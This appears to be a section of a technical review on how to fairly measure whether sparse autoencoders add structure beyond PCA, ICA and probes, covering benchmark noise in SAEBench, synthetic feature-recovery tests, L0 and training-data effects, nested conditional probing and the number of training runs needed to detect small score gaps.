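An SAE can add structure on one measure and lose it on another, even for a single concept. When each method describes an activation on the time-of-year circle with one number, twelve SAE latents leave 2.3% of the variance unexplained and one principal component leaves 50%. On this measure, the marginal structure is a gain of nearly 48 percentage points. But two principal components show the whole circle in calendar order, while a reader of the SAE's dictionary has to find the twelve latents and work out how they fit together. PCA has this advantage only if somebody has already selected the right words, whereas an SAE trained on general text could find the twelve latents without that selection. Doubling the number of latents to 24 would cut the unexplained variance to 0.6% but give the reader twice as many latents to find and fit together.

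## How could the added structure be measured fairly?

Many gaps between SAEs and simpler methods are only a few hundredths of a point. To interpret them, researchers need to know how much scores vary by chance and whether a higher score means a better SAE. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined both questions for six of the tests in SAEBench, a benchmark Chanin helped create.

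### How far the scores can be trusted

Chanin's first check was to score one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the random seed used in scoring. If the five scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two SAEs scored once each must differ by at least

$$t_{0.025,4}\,\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. The factor $t_{0.025,4}$, about 2.78, allows for having only five scores from which to estimate $s$, and $\sqrt{2}$ allows for noise in both of the scores being compared.

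The second check followed four SAEs through training, because a sensible score should rise as an SAE learns. For the third, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from known features, then computed the rank correlation between each test's scores and how closely the SAEs' directions matched those of the known features.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable gap | During training | Correlation with true quality |
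|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 | Rises | Not tested separately |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 | Rises | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | Rises | Needs real text |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.004 | Rises | Needs a real model |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | Falls for 2 of 4 SAEs | 0.65 |
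| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | Falls | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.04 | Rises | −0.03 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | Falls | 0.60 |

Chanin recommends abandoning the two tests that delete latents and measure the effect on probes. One of them, targeted probe perturbation, compares the damage to one class's probe with the damage to the others, and it usually deletes ten latents. At that setting, the smallest difference between scores that is reliable is larger than the average score, and the scores were unrelated to true quality.

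Spurious correlation removal measures how well deleting an SAE's latents erases an unwanted attribute from a probe. With 500 latents deleted, better SAEs tended to get lower scores, possibly because a good SAE stores a concept in a few latents, so most of the deletions destroy unrelated information. The metric looks better with ten latents deleted, but an SAE built from the true features still scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

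These failures weaken some earlier findings. Liu and Han used targeted probe perturbation, one of the failed tests, when they reported that ICA beat public SAEs if a small or moderate number of components were deleted. The evidence that larger dictionaries are worse at removing spurious correlations comes from the other failed test.

The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that used the 113 datasets Kantamneni and colleagues collected, instead of SAEBench's usual five. It also tuned each probe by cross-validation, which compares settings by testing them on each held-out part of the training data in turn. Chanin attributes the test's low noise to both changes.

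Even so, most of the scores cannot separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. When Chanin used one-latent probing on five datasets, a different variant scored best in each of the three sets of training runs.

### Tests with known answers

Artificial data can also show whether SAEs find the right features, which researchers cannot check directly on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction, with about 20 present at a time. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so its size and sparsity matched the data.

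When all the features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent.

Korznikov and colleagues then gave the features more realistic frequencies, from about 6% of activations down to three in a million. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

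These percentages weight very rare and common features equally. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE that finds only 8% of the features misses most of what the data contain, but it may still cover more than half of what is present in a typical activation. TopK's advantage also did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where partly random SAEs came about as close to the trained ones with TopK as with other SAE types.

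The features in this test overlap unusually heavily. A standard calculation for random directions puts the absolute cosine similarity between a typical feature and its nearest neighbour at about 0.36. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test in which the figure is only 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much as this in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

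SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and an average of 34 are present at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arranged 10,880 of them in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be present only if its parent is, just as an animal can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. Features with the same parent exclude one another, just as one animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Weaker correlations link features more generally. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, by contrast, every feature occurs independently.

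Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs in this test 4,096 latents, reasoning that real SAEs also have fewer latents than the model has features. They compared when each latent was active with when its closest feature was present. The best type of SAE, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

SAEs can therefore lose to probes even when every feature is a direction and activations are sparse sums of features, so their losses on real models are not in themselves evidence against the superposition hypothesis. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso blame the SAE designs and their training. The small dictionary probably explains some of the shortfall, since 4,096 latents cannot represent 16,384 features separately. But the SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' test had enough latents, and three of the four types still failed.

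An SAE that reconstructs its input better can even recover the features less well. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance on SynthSAEBench but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more variance and recovered the features less well, apparently because they had learned to exploit accidental overlaps between features. Stronger correlations between features also raised explained variance and slightly lowered F1 for SAEs generally, though the effect was smaller.

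The two research groups disagree about which type of SAE is best. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types on SynthSAEBench. At an L0 of 20, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. Matryoshka came last, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked it first. One reason may be that Korznikov and colleagues averaged over all true features, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso averaged only over features paired with a latent. An SAE that represents only a quarter of the features, but represents them very well, will score badly when all features are counted and well when only paired features are. The groups may also have used different training settings.

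In all these tests, features are straight directions, so nothing resembles the circle of months. The correlations and hierarchies are simplified, and nobody knows the right number of features or how often each should occur. When Chanin changed how often features occurred or how much their strength varied, the correlation between spurious correlation removal and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, although each variant had only five trained SAEs. Success on artificial data is therefore weak evidence that an SAE will work on a language model. Failure is more informative, because the data were built to suit SAEs, but it may still come from an unrealistic setting such as extreme crowding.

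### Choosing the claim and the control

Korznikov and colleagues suggest a short procedure for evaluating a new kind of SAE. Researchers train it alongside three partly random versions on the same data, score all four on the same tests, repeat this with several seeds where possible, and interpret each difference in scores separately instead of giving an overall pass or fail. This can show whether training the SAE's parts was worthwhile, but not whether the SAE adds anything to PCA, ICA or probes, so a test of marginal structure needs more steps.

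Researchers should first decide what kind of structure they expect the SAE to add, because each claim needs its own control and its own score:

| Claim | Control | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|
| Activations contain sparse directions | Random data with the same average and covariance | Variance explained outside PC1, at an equal description length |
| The language model learned these directions | The same network before training | Share of latents that recur across seeds |
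| SAE training found the directions | An SAE with frozen random parts | Editing, or probing with a few latents |
| Latents add to what older methods provide | The same number of random latents | Gain on new data when latents join the older method's outputs |

The second row includes recurrence across seeds because it separated a trained GPT-2 from a random one and automated interpretability did not. Researchers should choose the claim, control and score before they see any results. Otherwise they can keep changing the null model until the SAE beats it.

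### Matching L0, dictionary size and data

When two SAEs have different L0 values, one can score higher on one measure and lower on another. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of L0. They then paraphrased texts and measured how often latents active on the original text were also active on the paraphrase.

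Raising the limit on active latents from 32 to 128 lowered the average stability of rarer latents from 0.645 to 0.497. In the largest dictionary, the same change reduced the reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89. Dictionary size made a difference of only about two percentage points. A comparison between two SAEs with different L0 could therefore favour either one, depending on whether the researcher reported reconstruction or stability.

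Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to the cutoff in a TopK SAE. A latent drops out if a paraphrase lowers its score slightly or raises another latent's, and at an L0 of 128 the scores on either side of the cutoff are usually very close. Latents nearest the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

The comparison defines "rare" latents as those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, which leaves out many of the latents that people usually mean by rare. In a dictionary of 12,288 latents with an L0 of 32, the average latent is active on at most 0.26% of activations. Raising L0 also makes latents active more often, so the rare group probably contains different kinds of latents at each L0 setting.

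The amount of training data also matters. In the smallest dictionary, stability under paraphrase fell from 0.802 after 200,000 training tokens to 0.650 after 10 million. Researchers should train competing SAEs on the same activations and fit the older methods to as many of those activations as they can use. If the SAE still needs far more data, researchers should report this alongside the scores.

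### Strong baselines and structure that is already known

A fair comparison needs to test SAEs against strong methods, both those that use labels and those that don't. For sparse probing, the best candidate without labels is probably tuned ICA, which Liu and Han found consistently beat PCA and was competitive with public SAEs. The audit found sparse probing much sounder than targeted probe perturbation, so this result deserves more weight than ICA's win on the latter.

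When labels are available, SAEs should be compared with tuned probes that can use the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each of their probing methods and chose among them using validation data. Equal tuning matters because a researcher who adjusts the SAE for weeks and runs the baseline once will tend to find that the SAE performs better.

The next step is to subtract the average activation and the leading components that any simple method would find, then score every method on what remains. Removing PC1 is the most urgent, and PC1 inflates the scores of public dictionaries too. Delisle and Tan found that the fraction of variance left unexplained by Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, is about 2.1 times as large outside PC1 as its total score suggests.

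Delisle and Tan also tried starting one latent along PC1 and then training as usual. In GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred across seeds rose from 5.5% to 68%, but the variance left unexplained outside PC1 rose from 14.9% to 16.5%. Removing PC1 before training avoids this trade-off. Recurrence also depends on the type of SAE. For ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, at least 95% of the top 50 latents recurred in each of the eight models tested, even with PC1 left in. Researchers who compare a TopK SAE with an L1 SAE without removing PC1 may mistake this difference in recurrence for a difference in how well the two find features.

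Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) removed much more in *ReSAE*. They fitted a linear map that predicts a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's, and trained the later layer's SAE only on what the map could not predict. They then added the prediction back to reconstruct the full activation. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained 78% to 86% of the variance, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs.

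The new SAEs nevertheless preserved the model's predictions better when Poduval and colleagues replaced four layers at once. This held at every L0 they tried if each SAE received the original activations, but only at L0 values of 160 and 320 if each received activations that the earlier replacements had already altered. Removing known structure can therefore change which SAE looks better, and choosing by explained variance alone would have led to the wrong SAE for preserving predictions.

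### Adding latents to the baseline

Subtracting one method's score from another's can hide what the weaker method contributes. Suppose a set of texts uses "bank" in the financial sense 100 times. A principal component detects 80 of these uses. A latent detects only 30, but they include the 20 that the component misses. Subtraction gives the latent a score 50 lower than the component's, even though adding the latent to the component raises the number of detected uses from 80 to 100.

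Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed a way to measure such a contribution. They train one probe on the baseline's outputs $B$ and another on $B$ together with the new measurements $H$, and subtract:

$$\Delta = S(B, H) - S(B),$$

where $S$ is the score on new data. This is called a nested comparison, because the second probe has everything the first one has. The new measurements get credit for what they add and lose nothing for missing what the baseline already provides.

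Hewitt and colleagues applied the nested comparison to two older language models, ELMo and RoBERTa, with the input word vectors as the baseline. In RoBERTa, direct comparisons suggested that information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, faded in later layers. The nested comparison showed that only the part already available from the input vectors faded, while the part the model derived from context persisted into deeper layers.

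To apply this to SAEs, $B$ could contain ICA components, cluster memberships and the output of a tuned probe, and $H$ could contain a fixed number of latents. The probe's outputs must come from examples it did not see in training. Otherwise they will look more reliable than they are, and the second probe will give the latents too little weight.

The comparison also needs a control for the extra inputs. A latent is a nonlinear function of the activation, and even random nonlinear functions can help a linear probe. Researchers could therefore repeat the comparison with the same number of latents $R$ from an SAE whose encoder is frozen at random values, choosing them in the same way. The gain due to what the SAE's encoder has learned is then

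$$\big[S(B,H) - S(B)\big] - \big[S(B,R) - S(B)\big] = S(B,H) - S(B,R).$$

If the trained and random latents help equally, this is zero, however large the gain over $B$ alone.

Kantamneni and colleagues came closest to this design when they added SAE probes to a researcher's set of methods and found no average gain. But their procedure picks a single method for each dataset, so it would overlook a latent that finds 20 examples the ordinary probe misses if the latent's probe is worse overall. Their result is strong evidence that SAE probes seldom replace ordinary ones, but weaker evidence that latents add nothing to them. Nobody seems to have published a test that combines SAE latents with an ordinary probe.

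### Checking the effect on the model's output

A probe that reads latents tests only the encoder. Chanin demonstrated this by shuffling the decoder of a public SAE, so that each latent kept its rule for when to be active but contributed another latent's direction. The reconstructions were now wrong, yet two important scores did not change:

| SAE | Probing with five latents | Automated interpretability | Editing |
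|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Decoder shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights, same L0 | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

At least one score should therefore depend on the decoder, such as loss recovered or editing. Editing is the better test of a claim about particular latents, because an SAE can preserve the model's predictions without having a separate latent for any concept.

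The SAE with random weights in the last row is a useful baseline. It scored 0.744 on probing, so comparing the original's 0.858 with the 0.5 expected from guessing would be misleading.

### Is a gap of 0.03 real?

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones. The scores were 0.72 and 0.69 on one-latent probing, and 0.90 and 0.87 on automated interpretability, a gap of about 0.03 on each. By Chanin's thresholds for single runs, the probing gap is too small to trust because it is below 0.035, but the interpretability gap looks real because it exceeds 0.016.

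However, the two studies used different set-ups, which could change both verdicts. For interpretability, Chanin's threshold is for a sample of 1,000 latents, whereas Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 latents once. With a fifth as many latents, the random error should be about $\sqrt{5}$ times as large, which raises the threshold to roughly 0.035, and the gap is no longer clear. When Chanin scored 200 latents in a separate experiment, the standard deviation was 0.010 instead of 0.004, close to the expected increase.

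The probing threshold of 0.035 comes from one SAE with 65,000 latents. Chanin's standard deviations for three other public SAEs imply thresholds between 0.012 and 0.024, so a gap of 0.03 would exceed all three of those thresholds but not 0.035.

But these thresholds account only for the noise from rescoring the same SAE, and retraining adds more. Across three training runs, Korznikov and colleagues' probing scores had standard deviations of 0.026 for the trained SAE and 0.014 for the partly random one. The standard deviation for Chanin's rescoring was 0.009. On these figures, the gap between the two SAEs' probing scores was not statistically significant. If the true gap is 0.03, researchers would need about ten training runs of each kind of SAE for an 80% chance of detecting it.

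Scoring with five latents instead of one could settle the question sooner. The same two SAEs then scored 0.85 and 0.80, a gap well above Chanin's threshold of 0.012. Running this comparison on the 113 datasets would probably reduce the noise further.

### What researchers have and have not done

Most of the steps exist somewhere in the literature, but no study seems to have combined them:

| Step | Done so far | Still to do |
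|---|---|---|
| Null model | Untrained networks and partly random SAEs | SAEs trained on random data with the same covariance as real activations |
| Equal L0, dictionary size and data | Korznikov and colleagues, for trained and partly random SAEs | The same for SAEs and tuned ICA |
| Tuned baselines | Kantamneni and colleagues with labels, Liu and Han without | Both kinds in one comparison |
| Removing leading components | Delisle and Tan, for reconstruction and repeatability | A comparison with ICA and clusters on what remains |
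| Nested comparison | Hewitt and colleagues, for layers of older language models | SAE latents added to a baseline's outputs |
| Effect on the output | Loss and editing tests, in several studies | The same tests on latents that pass the nested comparison |
| Repeated training | Usually two to five runs | About ten, for gaps near 0.03 |

The training time is manageable for a small model. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each SAE on one graphics processor. At that rate, ten runs each of a trained SAE and its three partly random versions would take about 480 hours, or 20 days, on one processor, plus scoring time.
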